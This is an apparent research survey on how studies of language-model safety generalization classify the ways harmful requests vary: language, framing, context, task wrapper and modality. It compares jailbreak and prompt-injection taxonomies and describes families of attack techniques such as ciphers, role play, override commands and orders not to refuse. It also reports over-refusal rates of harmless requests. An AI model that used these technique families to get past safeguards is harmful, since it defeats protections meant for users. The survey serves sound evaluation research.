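# Taxonomies of shift axes in studies of language model safety generalization

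## What a shift axis is

Developers pretrain a large language model to predict text from a large and varied body of documents, then train it to follow instructions. In safety training, they also show it requests for harmful help and reward responses that withhold that help. These requests are only a sample, mostly in English and limited in style, whereas users write in many languages, attach documents and stories, and ask the model to carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Research on safety generalization tests whether the safe behavior persists when a harmful request takes a form that safety training did not contain. *SG-Bench* (Mou, Zhang and Ye, 2024) made an early comparison of this kind across types of task and prompt. A shift axis is one respect in which the form of a request can differ from those in safety training, such as its language, and a taxonomy of shift axes lists these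 respects so that researchers can state what a test covers.

Developers have mostly trained language models to be safe by refusing to help. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI traditionally taught its ChatGPT models either to comply in full or to refuse outright. Under the looser rule OpenAI adopted with GPT-5, the model may answer fully, answer in general terms without operational detail, or decline and suggest something safer. A tester who counts only refusals as safe would score a harmless general answer as a failure, so tests should count harmful help instead.

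### Two error rates

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that receive a harmful answer or action. A plainly worded request in Hindi counts as an attack even if nobody is trying to trick the model. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that researchers often compare success rates that measure different things. In one case, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, translated harmful requests into languages with little training data and sent them to three small open models. The success rate was 96.0% by keyword matching, which counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase, and 2.7% when a language model also graded how specific and convincing each reply was. The researchers read 50 of one model's replies and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English.

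The number of attempts also affects the reported success rate. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K, so a 1% chance per attempt grows to about 60% over 90 attempts. Two studies can therefore vary the same property of a prompt and still report rates that aren't comparable, because they allow different numbers of attempts.

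Over-refusal is the refusal of a harmless request. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) measures it by replacing the harmful words in harmful prompts with harmless ones. Two of the eight open models tested, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-20B, each gave harmful answers to 0.4% of translated harmful prompts, but Qwen refused 3.5% of the harmless counterparts and GPT-OSS refused 31.8%. Human reviewers agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels they checked, so both over-refusal figures are probably too high, but mislabeling can't easily explain the difference between the models because they received the same prompts. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a single measure, the harm gap, which is the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the rate on matched harmless ones. Developers have reason to publish results for both harmful and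 harmless requests, as Anthropic does in its report on Claude Opus 5.

### Shift, axis, level and cell

*Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026) is a set of 108 unethical but ordinary-sounding workplace requests for models that can operate software tools. In one harmful request, a manager asks an AI assistant to set the company's hiring software to hide every woman who applies.

A *shift* is a difference between the test prompts and the safety training data. A *shift axis*, such as language, is one way a test prompt can differ from that data while the requested harm stays the same. A *level* is one setting on an axis, such as Hindi on the language axis, and a *cell* is a combination of one level from each axis.

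Bonás and colleagues wrote each request in five languages and with six versions of social pressure (none, or one added sentence such as an appeal to a superior's authority). They ran each version under two system prompts, the standing instructions that come before the user's message. This gives 5 × 6 × 2 = 60 combinations for each request and 6,480 cases for each model. They held everything else constant, so every request was text and every model had the same 21 tools.

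In one illustration, they held the pressure and the system prompt constant and changed only the language of the hiring request. Llama-3.3-70B set the filter in four languages and refused in the fifth. One request is weak evidence about languages in general. A language model translated the request, and the team did not systematically check the translations bilingually, so some of the wording may have changed along with the language.

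### Keeping the correct response fixed

The formal version of this idea comes from Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, who reviewed 449 papers on how language systems cope with unfamiliar data. Their taxonomy goes by the name GenBench. (It has five "axes" of its own, but those classify studies, by motivation for instance, and not prompts.) Write x for an input and y for the correct output. Then

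p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x)

where p(x) describes which inputs turn up and how often, and p(y | x) describes which output is correct for a given input. GenBench sorts shifts by which factor changes between training and testing:

- Covariate shift: p(x) changes and p(y | x) stays fixed.
- Label shift: p(x) stays fixed and p(y | x) changes. "It doesn't run" is a complaint in a software review and may be praise in a review of mascara.
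- Full shift: both change.
- Multiple shifts: a study compares more than two sets of data, for example pretraining, later training and test data.
- Assumed shift: researchers take it for granted that test and training data differ, and do not check.

A safety test needs p(y | x) to stay fixed because otherwise a changed response is not evidence of failure. If the hiring request is translated into Hindi, the right response is still to refuse. But if the tester adds that the user is auditing the software for sex discrimination and wants to run the filter on dummy records, helping may be correct. A model that refuses the original request and helps the auditor has then behaved well, but a scorer who kept the old answer would record a safety failure.

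A shift axis, in the sense used here, changes a request x into a version T(x) that has the same correct response. This is slightly stricter than covariate shift, where the rule for responding stays the same but can give different answers to the two versions. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) includes both situations in tests of AI agents that work under limited permissions. When the researchers reworded a permission without changing its meaning, the correct action stayed the same. When they widened the permission, the rule "stay within what is authorized" still held, but more actions became correct, and the safety-trained agent rightly used them. Only the rewording counts as a shift along an axis here. The corresponding target for the model's behavior, in notation simplified from *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (Li, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026),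 is A(f(x)) ≈ A(f(T(x))), where f is the model and A scores how harmful its reply is.

Neuwinger and colleagues made this condition a working requirement called harm fidelity, which means that a compliant answer to any variant must still be unsafe. Language models checked each variant, and then human safety experts fluent in the languages reviewed a sample. The experts agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels. The other 9% is not small compared with the study's attack success rates, many of which are below 5%.

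The correct response also depends on whose policy applies. Yuan and colleagues show two prompts that request the same technical information, one worded neutrally and one with a stronger hint of bad intent. OpenAI's o3, an earlier model trained on refusals, answered the neutral prompt in full and refused the other. Both responses might be correct under a policy based on the user's apparent intent, but the full answer was a mistake under a policy based on what the answer would enable. The correct response to identical text can also differ between users. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse more widely for users it has flagged as potentially high risk. A tester therefore has to name the policy and hold the user's status constant.

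Safety testing usually relies on assumed shift, because outsiders cannot see the training data of commercial models. If a developer included plenty of Hindi in safety training, a high refusal rate in Hindi is not evidence of generalization. Researchers who control the training data can create a known shift. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a model trained to refuse harmful questions about pictures, but given no examples of refusing harmful requests to locate something in a picture. It refused the locating requests about as often as it had before safety training. Training on locating requests alone raised refusals of both kinds, so the transfer ran mostly one way, but it also caused some over-refusal. Developers can also help by disclosing when they built their evaluations. A revision to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) clarifies which alignment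 evaluations the company constructed after training. The prompts in those evaluations cannot have been in the training data, although prompts of the same form may have been.

### Mismatched generalization

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives the usual explanation for why form matters. It studied GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, all long since superseded, and proposed two reasons why jailbreaks work. Jailbreaks are rewritten prompts that get a model to do what it was trained to avoid. The first reason is competing objectives, where a prompt sets the model's training to follow instructions against its training to be safe. The second is mismatched generalization. Pretraining uses far more data than safety training, and more varied data, so a model acquires abilities that safety training never covers. The model can therefore understand some inputs that it has not learned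 to refuse, and it responds to them competently without the safety training taking effect.

Wei and colleagues sorted replies into refusals, on-topic answers and unclear cases, which included replies from a model that had not understood the prompt. When they put harmful requests into a certain text encoding, GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to understand them. The more capable GPT-4 could read them and answered some, so its added ability made it vulnerable. They argued that scale alone would not fix this, because larger models learn to read more kinds of input and safety training is not guaranteed to generalize as widely. They called for "safety-capability parity", meaning safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model they protect.

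They could not inspect the training data, so they inferred their explanation from the model's behavior. Li and colleagues have since run a more controlled test. They devised an artificial, reversible way of rewriting text. At first, Llama3-8B-Instruct scored zero on ordinary tasks in the new form and gave no harmful answers. They then trained it on harmless material in that form, after which it scored about as high on three tests of knowledge and reasoning as it did in plain text. Its rate of harmful answers reached 40.3% in the new form, against 1.7% in plain text. Further training can itself weaken refusals, but that probably does not explain most of the difference, because the plain-text rate was so low. The test used artificial character-level codes, and it is unclear how far the result applies to more natural changes.

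If mismatched generalization is right, a test's results depend largely on which shifts the tester chooses. The model will refuse harmful requests in forms close to its safety training data. It will also give hardly any harmful answers to requests in forms it cannot read, and a tester may mistake this incomprehension for safety. Failures occur when the model understands a request but has not learned to refuse it. A result at any level of shift therefore needs a check that the model can do harmless tasks at that level. The list of forms to test also needs updating over time, because the set of inputs that models understand keeps growing.

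### Five working axes

One way to organize the possible changes is into five axes. The table starts from a case in which the manager types a single English sentence asking the assistant to set the hiring filter, with no reason given and no earlier conversation. Each row changes one thing about this case and keeps the rest the same.

| Axis | What changes | The hiring request after the change |
|---|---|---|
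| Surface form | The language, script or encoding of the request | The manager writes in Hindi |
| Framing | The purpose, speaker or story given for the request | The manager adds that a director has approved the filter |
| Conversational context | Everything in the model's input besides the request: system prompt, earlier turns, long documents | The same sentence comes at the end of a long exchange about staff rotas |
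| Task wrapper | The operation the model performs on the harmful content | The manager asks for a script that applies the filter |
| Modality | The channel that carries the request: text, image, audio or video | The manager says the sentence aloud |

This is a working scheme with some awkward boundaries, and other researchers divide prompts differently. The director's approval counts as framing when the manager mentions it and as conversational context when it appears in the system prompt. A script that nobody has run yet is arguably a lesser harm than a filter already in place, and if so, the task wrapper has changed the request as well as its form. Neuwinger and colleagues treat culture as a separate axis, and for some of their prompts they replace the target of the harm with a local equivalent. Whether that is still the same harm is a matter of judgment, and the five axes have no obvious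 place for this substitution.

The scheme would have a serious problem if many prompts fitted two axes equally well, or if testers could not move along one axis without also moving along another. It would be less useful if the axes interacted strongly, so that the effect of two changes together could not be predicted from their separate effects. Bonás and colleagues report results that are weak evidence of interaction. Under a system prompt with explicit ethical instructions, models took harmful actions more often in Portuguese than in English, but the data did not support a difference between Spanish and English. Under a neutral system prompt, the data supported a difference for Spanish but not for Portuguese. This evidence is weak because it rests on differences that reached statistical significance under one prompt but not the other, and because many models took no harmful actions under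 the ethical prompt, which left little room for languages to differ.

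## What published category schemes divide prompts by

The five working axes sort changes by what a tester alters in the prompt. Most published schemes sort by something else, because researchers built them to compare attacks, label prompts they had collected or satisfy auditors. The same method can therefore end up in unrelated categories. DrAttack, a published jailbreak method, breaks a request into parts and swaps in milder words. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreakRadar*, file it under obfuscation because of the substituted words. Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, cite it under decomposition because of the splitting. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, call it a "strategy", their name for manipulations that people design. (SoK stands for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of survey.)

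Published schemes mostly divide prompts by how the text changes, why researchers think the change works, which part of the input it affects, or how the prompt came about. Few use one principle throughout.

### How the text changes

Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *SORRY-Bench*, wrote 440 unsafe instructions, ten for each of 44 topics, all phrased as plain commands. They then rewrote every instruction in 20 ways:

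- Six writing styles: questions, slang, uncommon dialects, technical terms, misspellings and role play.
- Five persuasion techniques: logical appeal, authority endorsement, expert endorsement, evidence-based persuasion and misrepresentation.
- Four encodings: ASCII codes, Morse code and two letter-substitution ciphers.
- Five languages: Malayalam, Tamil, Marathi, Simplified Chinese and French.

The researchers wanted a balanced dataset because earlier ones had many more requests on some topics than on others, and one widely used set consists entirely of commands. Every version starts from the same 440 requests, so a tester can compare any one rewriting with the plain command while the harm stays fixed. An average over all 20 rewritings is harder to interpret. Five of them are persuasion techniques, so persuasion makes up a quarter of the average regardless of how often users try it. The encoded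 prompts also differ from the plain commands in conversational context, because the researchers wrapped each one in a template with worked examples to help the model understand the code.

*A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026) presents version 0.7 of the jailbreak benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs shared tests of AI systems. It arranges changes to a single message in a tree with four main branches. Perturbation alters spelling or wording but keeps the meaning. Encoding Abuse hides the request in a code, special characters or a structured format. Overt Carriers covers open challenges to the rules, through override commands or personas. Composition & Ordering depends on arrangement, such as a harmless scene placed before the harmful request, or fragments that the model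 has to reassemble.

MLCommons sorts prompts into a tree of categories and requires each prompt to have exactly one place in it, because it wants a benchmark that outside auditors can check. Auditors need to know why the benchmark includes one attack and omits another, and whether a better score reflects a safer model or an easier set of prompts. Shift axes are independent dimensions, but MLCommons chose a tree instead because it makes prompts easier to place and results easier to report.

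That purpose justifies fixed categories with stable counts from one release to the next, but it is weaker evidence that these four branches are the right ones. The team graded eight earlier frameworks against six requirements and found that none met more than three, but it had written the requirements with its own benchmark in mind. The tree is also inconsistent with its own principle in places. The first split within Perturbation is by origin, separating hand edits to a single prompt from reusable changes produced by automated rewriting or search. Look-alike characters count as Perturbation, while other Unicode tricks count as Encoding Abuse. Version 0.7 includes no model scores because the team had not yet checked how reliable its automatic graders were for each type of attack.

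### Why the change is supposed to work

Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, in *Guarding the Guardrails*, sort prompts by the mechanism that they think gets each one past the safeguards. They presented the scheme at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. In their study, 48 students tried to break the rules of a small Italian language model, which produced 1,364 conversations. The researchers labeled these with seven families:

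- Impersonation and fictional scenarios.
- Privilege escalation: claims that the user or the model has special permissions.
- Persuasion.
- Cognitive overload: distracting tasks, or very long inputs.
- Encoding and obfuscation.
- Goal conflict: instructions that compete with the safety rules, such as an order not to refuse.
- Data poisoning: misleading examples, false premises or gradual escalation within the conversation.

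One conversation can have several labels. The published counts add up to 2,457, or about 1.8 labels per conversation. They include two extra categories, one for automatically generated triggers and one for plain requests.

The researchers wanted labels to help people build detectors, and there is some evidence that theirs help. GPT-5 recognized 78.0% of 91 successful attacks when its prompt included the taxonomy and 65.9% without it. The test contained no harmless conversations, so the taxonomy may also have increased false alarms. GPT-5 was much worse at naming the techniques. Even with the taxonomy, it found on average only 26% of the top-level labels the researchers had assigned. The task was hard because GPT-5 had to pick out the techniques likely to succeed without seeing the model's final reply. Still, two people might not label the same conversation alike.

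Labels of this kind also imply a cause. Giarrusso and colleagues link encoding to mismatched generalization, and goal conflict to competing objectives, the two explanations that Wei and colleagues proposed. These links are inferences, because a conversation log records what the user wrote and what the model answered, but not why the model complied.

Hong and colleagues keep what the attacker does apart from the weakness that the attack exploits. They posted their survey in October 2025 and have since extended it to 272 studies. Their list of weaknesses has nine entries:

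- handling of input and output formats
- overreliance on user instructions
- psychological manipulation
- hypothetical scenarios
- learning from examples in the prompt
- ambiguous context
- compliance under special conditions
- role play
- features of the surrounding system, such as function calls

The survey gives each method every label that applies, and warns that the labels alone do not establish causality. Using multiple labels helps it map the literature, because readers can find the same method under several headings. The overlap also makes the numbers for each heading harder to use.

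### Which part of the input changes

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme from the AI safety organization FAR.AI that lists five layers of the input an attack can affect: the system prompt, the message history, the user prompt, the tools (their definitions and the results they return) and follow-up turns. Four of the five are parts of what this taxonomy calls conversational context, so a tester can use those four as levels when varying context.

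The scheme also contains 67 building blocks, which it sorts by their role in an attack:

- 23 core strategies carry the harmful request and can work alone.
- 21 augmentations strengthen an attack without carrying the request.
- 17 transforms convert the content into another code, language or medium.
- 6 follow-ups are fixed messages that the tester sends after the model has replied.

These roles describe how the pieces fit together, and each of the three largest groups spans at least two axes. Core strategies include stories, which change the framing, and unfinished documents or code, which change the task wrapper. Augmentations include appeals to false authority (framing) and invented earlier turns (conversational context). Transforms cover both surface form and modality, so a result reported "for transforms" combines prompts in cipher with prompts in pictures.

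FAR.AI uses the list to define a minimum standard. The blocks come mostly from public sources, and the list deliberately leaves some techniques out, such as optimized inputs. A model that fails against widely available techniques lacks protections that other developers already use. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that a pass shows much less than a failure. The tests also may not have covered everything the five layers can describe. According to the description of the test runs, each prompt reached the model as a single user message with optional follow-ups, so the results may provide little information about the system prompt or the tools.

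### How the prompt came about

Chu and colleagues collected 17 attack methods and asked two things about each: whether it changes the original question at all, and if so, how the attacker produces the new prompt. This gives six categories:

- Human-based methods reuse prompts that people have shared online.
- Obfuscation-based methods translate, encode or reword the question.
- Heuristic-based methods mutate existing prompts, for example with a genetic algorithm.
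- Feedback-based methods revise a prompt in response to scores or other signals from earlier attempts.
- Fine-tuning-based methods train a separate model to write attacks.
- Generation-parameter-based methods leave the question alone and change the settings that control how the model picks its words.

Obfuscation is the odd one out, because it describes the text, while the other five describe where the attack comes from.

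Xu and colleagues mix principles more freely. Their seven types are attacks guided by output probabilities or other internal signals, small textual edits, prompts written by another language model, conversations over several rounds, attacks on flaws in particular models, human-designed strategies, and templates with automatic variations. They give each method one label, for its dominant mechanism. Hong and colleagues first divide attack techniques by the attacker's access to the model. For attackers who can only send prompts and read replies, they list five groups: modifying the prompt, searching automatically, using other language models, spreading the attack over several turns, and exploiting known weaknesses. Attackers who can see inside the model may also alter it or use its internal signals to guide a search.

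A prompt's origin matters when comparing the resources attacks require or the defenses that would stop them, as Chu and colleagues do. It matters less in a test of generalization, because the same text presents the model with the same shift whether a person or a search algorithm produced it.

Averages for these categories can also depend heavily on which methods each category includes. Hong and colleagues ran 20 attacks against 11 models under matched settings. Attacks that used other language models seemed to have an advantage on models whose internals were open to the attacker, but this reversed when the researchers left out a single method. The same problem can arise on a shift axis if a tester samples only two or three levels.

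### What the training data contained

None of these schemes classifies prompts by their distance from the safety training data, although a change counts as a shift only if it moves the prompt away from that data. An older scheme, in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)* by Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), comes closer. They studied reward models, which developers use in training to judge which of two replies is better. For each of 69 pairs of datasets, they fine-tuned a reward model on one and tested it on the other, so they knew what each shift was rather than assuming it.

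Six of their eight categories are "extreme" shifts, meant only to be large:

- Skill: for example, from programming to US history.
- Response quality: from telling bad replies from worse ones to telling good from better.
- Difficulty: from easy instructions to hard ones.
- Pretraining similarity: from ordinary instructions to unusual puzzles.
- Encoding: from English to Spanish, or to words separated by commas.
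- Context: for example, from answering history questions to writing a textbook passage or exam questions.

The other two categories test for specific faults. "Unwanted personas" includes prompts that offer money for disobeying an instruction, and "spurious cues" includes cases where the better reply was always the shorter one in training but is always the longer one in the test.

After training on Python problems, a reward model built on LLaMA-30B reached 84% accuracy on US history. Clymer and colleagues divide this score by the accuracy the model can reach when trained on examples of the target task, which gives 87% here. The ratio separates poor generalization from lack of ability. The same model did much worse on many of the probing shifts, where the prompts often looked ordinary, so the visible size of a change was a poor guide to whether the model would generalize poorly in these experiments.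 It is uncertain whether this holds for refusals, because a reward model compares two finished replies and doesn't decide whether to help. Changes in skill and difficulty also change what the user is asking for, so they aren't shift axes in the sense used here.

### Grids and mined lists

*Rainbow Teaming* (2024) sets up a grid of categories and runs an automated search to fill it with large numbers of prompts that get unsafe replies. One axis of the grid is the category of risk and the other is the "attack style", such as role play or authority manipulation (*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, 2025). *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) used a version with 10 risks and 12 styles, which yields 120 prompts per run, and repeated the process until it had 800 prompts for safety training.

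The grid works well for that purpose because it forces variety, but it has two weaknesses as a measuring instrument. First, each prompt has only one style, so a request in slang from a fictional character has to count as either slang or role play. Second, the search looks for any prompt that suits a cell and doesn't keep the request the same across styles, so a difference between two styles may come from the requests rather than the styles themselves.

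*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) takes its categories from data. The researchers picked out jailbreak tactics by hand from two collections of real conversations with chatbots, used GPT-4 to find more, and grouped the results into clusters. Role play, coded language, fictional characters, "surrogate modality" and the denial of ethical constraints were among the most common themes. The largest clusters covered only a small fraction of the tactics, which suggests that a fixed list of a dozen styles would miss many of them. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) reports that the collection contains over 13,000 tactics and over 50,000 harmful requests, which the method combines at random. A mined list is good evidence that people have tried the tactics on it, but it has no fixed set of levels, so a tester can't say what share of them a test has covered.

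### The schemes on the five axes

The table places each scheme's categories on the five working axes. A dash means that the scheme has no category on that axis. The row for *WildTeaming at Scale* covers only the most common themes.

| Scheme | Surface form | Framing | Conversational context | Task wrapper | Modality | Off the axes or hard to place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clymer and colleagues | Encoding | Fiction, within "context" | – | Textbook and question writing, within "context" | – | Skill, quality, difficulty, pretraining similarity, personas, spurious cues |
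| *Rainbow Teaming* | Some attack styles, such as slang | Other attack styles, such as role play | – | – | – | Risk category |
| *WildTeaming at Scale* | Coded language | Role play, fictional characters | – | – | – | Surrogate modality, denial of ethical constraints |
| Xie and colleagues | Languages, encodings, five writing styles | Role play, persuasion | – | – | – | – |
| Chu and colleagues | Obfuscation | Some human-based prompts | – | – | – | Heuristic, feedback, fine-tuning, generation parameters |
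| Hong and colleagues | Obfuscation and encoding, synonyms | Concealed intent, scenarios, role play, psychological manipulation | Multi-turn attacks, examples in the prompt | Format exploitation, decomposition | Part of "defensive mechanism bypass" | Automated search, use of other models, changes to the model |
| Xu and colleagues | Textual edits, most flaws | Part of "strategy" | Multi-round attacks | Part of "strategy" | – | Internal signals, model-written prompts, templates |
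| Maple and colleagues | Perturbation, Encoding Abuse | Most Overt Carriers, scene-setting | – | Reassembly of fragments | – | Override commands |
| Timm and colleagues | Most transforms | Part of core strategies and augmentations | Follow-ups, part of augmentations | Part of core strategies | Part of transforms | Orders not to refuse |
| Giarrusso and colleagues | Encoding and obfuscation | Impersonation, persuasion, privilege escalation | Data poisoning, very long inputs | Part of cognitive overload | Images, within "embedded prompting" | Most of goal conflict, automatic attacks |

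The schemes disagree most clearly about role play. In SORRY-Bench, Xie and colleagues call it a writing style, alongside slang and misspellings. Giarrusso and colleagues group it with fictional scenarios, Maple and colleagues with override commands, and Xu and colleagues with persuasion and code. Timm and colleagues treat a story that contains the request as a core strategy, but a persona in the system prompt as an augmentation. The SORRY-Bench grouping comes from *Rainbow Teaming*, which supplied five of the benchmark's six writing styles and used "attack style" to mean any way of drawing out an unsafe reply. With this grouping, a model that is weak only against role play gets a worse average for writing styles, and a reader may conclude that it has trouble with slang or spelling.

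Only Xie and colleagues give languages their own main group. Chu and colleagues put Zulu in the same category as a computer encoding. Giarrusso and colleagues similarly group languages with encodings, but separate languages with little training data one level further down. Averaging results across languages and encodings can mislead, because a low rate of harmful answers to encoded prompts may only mean that the model can't read them.

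Different papers can use the same term to mean different things. "Context" in GENIES refers mostly to the kind of text the model has to write, which is closer to a task wrapper than to conversational context. Giarrusso and colleagues use "data poisoning" to mean misleading material in the conversation, while Maple and colleagues use it to mean corrupted training data. Anyone who combines results from several papers has to compare the definitions, and preferably some of the prompts.

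The comparison also shows two weak points in the five axes. Several schemes have a category for rewording within one language, through synonyms or paraphrase. The table lists this under surface form, although that axis is defined by language, script and encoding. Instructions about the reply, such as an order not to refuse, are harder to place. They give no purpose, speaker or story, and they don't change the task. By definition they fall under conversational context, because they are part of the input but not of the request, yet they have little in common with a long document or an earlier turn. A tester who includes them should report them separately.

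These disputes stem from a choice between giving each prompt one label or several. Maple and colleagues want one label per prompt, so that counts add up and two annotators reach the same answer. Hong and colleagues object that a single dominant label hides combinations. Both positions suit their purposes, and the choice matters most for prompts that the tester didn't write. A tester who deliberately changes a plain request already knows what changed and can record a level on every axis.

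## Assigning a prompt that changes several things at once

A request in Hindi that also gives the model a character to play differs from the plain English request in both language and framing. Maple and colleagues put each prompt in exactly one lowest-level category of the MLCommons tree. A tester can instead record a value on every axis, here Hindi for surface form and role play for framing.

### One category per prompt

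MLCommons set six requirements for its scheme:

1. It covers only what a user can do in a single message to a finished model. This leaves out poisoned training data and manipulation over several turns.
2. The top level sorts prompts by how they get past safeguards, not by type of harm or part of the system.
3. Every prompt belongs to exactly one lowest-level category.
4. Each branch divides by a single criterion.
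5. Every category has concrete prompts that a tester can run.
6. Together, the categories span the main families of attack, including encoding, translation and composition.

Maple and colleagues argue that without the third requirement, inconsistent labels would distort the success rate for each category. A prompt with two categories would also count twice, which would inflate coverage figures and make releases hard to compare.

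The scheme classifies a prompt that combines several techniques by its dominant one. If none clearly dominates, the current version has no category for the prompt. The counts are clean partly because they leave out these prompts, which are the hardest to classify, so it matters how common they are.

Mixed prompts are common in at least two collections. In the student conversations that Giarrusso and colleagues labeled, an innocent-looking setting such as academic research was the only technique in 51 conversations and one of several in 240. *SoK: PIAtlas* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) covers prompt injection, in which an attacker's text overrides the instructions of an application or its user. It sorts 4,663 attack templates into six classes and allows several classes per template. Only 38.3% of the templates have a single class, but this overstates how often a labeler would struggle to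 choose one, because 99.2% of templates belong to a class that covers any instruction to the model. The 23% with three or more classes have at least two besides that one, so a labeler under the one-category rule would have to decide which of several techniques dominates.

### A value on every axis

Timm and colleagues record each FAR.AI test prompt as a composite of their building blocks. For each block, they record which part of the input it acts on and its settings, such as which structured format it uses.

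This record lets them estimate each block's contribution by subtracting the success rate of prompts without the block from the rate of prompts with it. They did this on randomly assembled prompts, in which the blocks vary independently. It would be less reliable on prompts collected from users, who tend to combine certain techniques, making the effect of each harder to separate.

FAR.AI's scheme allows at most one transform per prompt, because chains of transforms tend to produce text that the model can't parse. Translation and conversion to an image both count as transforms, so the test never includes a Hindi request shown as an image.

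Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, also record a value on every dimension. Their scheme describes prompt injections in which the attacker plants instructions in material that the model reads, such as an email. It has nine dimensions with two values each, including whether the user can see the planted instruction and whether it arrives in one piece or several. Some values depend on facts outside the text. For example, a labeler can't tell whether an email comes from a trusted source without knowing the system's policy. In such cases the researchers mark the value as unknown.

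### Four prompts under both rules

The table codes four kinds of prompt under both rules. The placements in the middle column follow MLCommons' definitions, but MLCommons did not make them, and another labeler might dispute some of them. All four kinds are text, so modality stays the same.

| Prompt | One category in the MLCommons tree | Values that differ from the plain request |
|---|---|---|
| Translated role play: a message in Hindi gives the model a character and puts the request to that character | Overt Carriers because of the persona, or out of scope because of the language | Surface form: Hindi. Framing: role play |
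| Encoded request in a decoding task: the user asks the model to decode a text and act on the result | Encoding Abuse | Surface form: encoded. Task wrapper: decode, then act |
| Misspelled request after a harmless scene, in one message | Perturbation or Composition & Ordering; no place if neither dominates | Surface form: misspelled. Framing: story |
| Request with a claim of a director's approval, after a long exchange about other matters | Out of scope because it takes several turns | Framing: claimed approval. Conversational context: long unrelated exchange |

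Maple and colleagues are inconsistent about prompts like the translated role play. They exclude multilingual attacks from this version, but their sixth requirement mentions translation. If a labeler includes the prompt anyway and files it under personas, the record won't show that it was in Hindi. A model that fails on such prompts would then appear weak against personas, even if the Hindi caused the failures.

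The encoded request fits Encoding Abuse, but that label doesn't record that the prompt also asks the model to decode, so the tester could not distinguish a model that answers any encoded request from one that answers only when decoding is part of the task. Damianakis and Psounis have a written rule for the similar case of translation. Asking the model to translate a text counts as manipulating the instruction, writing the text in another language counts as obfuscation, and a prompt can do both. A labeler should also note whether the task stops at decoding, since decoding alone doesn't fulfill the request.

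Recording every axis also has drawbacks. The totals no longer add up to the number of prompts, because one prompt appears under several headings. One value per axis may also be too few, since a prompt can both give the model a fictional role and claim that the user has special authority, and both belong to framing. Damianakis and Psounis found a comparable pair of classes together in 482 of their templates, or about 10%. A list of values also doesn't show how the changes are arranged, such as whether the whole role play is in Hindi or only the request inside it. FAR.AI partly avoids this by tying each block to a part of the input.

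More values also give labelers more chances to disagree. If two labelers agree on each of five axes 95% of the time, and their errors are independent, they agree on all five only about 77% of the time (0.95^5).

Even so, recording every axis is better for a test of generalization. A tester can reduce the full record to a single category with a written priority rule, such as "encoding before framing", but can't recover the full record from a single category.

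### How often labelers agree

Several studies of prompt injection report how consistently people or language models apply such labels. In *AutoPI* (2026), annotators used one fixed prompt that listed every definition to label 2,485 distinct texts from successful attacks. Agreement between two annotators, measured as the number of labels they shared divided by the number of distinct labels they used between them, averaged 0.96 for broad classes, 0.90 for techniques and 0.84 for the finest categories. In one case, three annotators all called a text a plain command but split between two subcategories.

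Annotators can agree on a label that doesn't match what the attacker did. For 132 of the successful attacks, the researchers knew which subcategory the attack generator had started from. The labels included that subcategory in 73% of cases, the right technique in 78% and the right class in 85%. Some of the mismatches may not be labeling errors, because the generator may not always have produced the kind of attack it was supposed to.

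Damianakis and Psounis used a language model to label their templates, and one of the two researchers labeled 300 records without seeing the model's answers. They compared the model's labels with the human's using an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missing and extra labels. The score was 0.97 for classes and 0.92 for techniques. The human labeler had helped design the taxonomy, so people new to it might agree with the model less often. The class score is also higher because nearly every template belongs to one class. If two labelers each assigned a label to 99% of prompts at random, they would agree on it about 98% of the time.

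Cohen's kappa corrects for this kind of chance agreement:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of agreement and p_e is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Chang and colleagues compared labels from four language models with human labels on 1,049 cases. The labels matched completely on two dimensions because fixed rules assigned them. Disagreements were mainly about meaning, such as whether the planted instruction concerned the same topic as the user's task. The researchers' convention treats booking a hotel and booking a flight as separate topics, though both are travel. Part of the difficulty was deciding how broadly to define a topic, which a more precise definition can settle.

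All three schemes let one attack carry several labels, so we can't tell from their figures whether the one-category rule would be more or less repeatable. The schemes also describe prompt injections, and labelers may find the five axes easier or harder to apply than those labels.

### Axes tied by construction

Some properties of a prompt change together even when the tester is careful. Translating the hiring request from English into Hindi normally changes the script from Latin to Devanagari. It usually also changes the number of tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes), because tokenizers tend to split less common languages more finely. It often changes the register too, because Hindi has several words for "you" that differ in politeness, so the translator has to choose a level of formality that the English sentence leaves open.

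A comparison between the two versions therefore measures the combined effect of all these changes. The tester can separate some of them, for example by writing Hindi in Latin letters, which changes the language but keeps the script. Formality is harder to separate, so the tester should choose one level and record it.

Unlike interactions, ties of this kind are facts about the prompts and exist before any model reads them.

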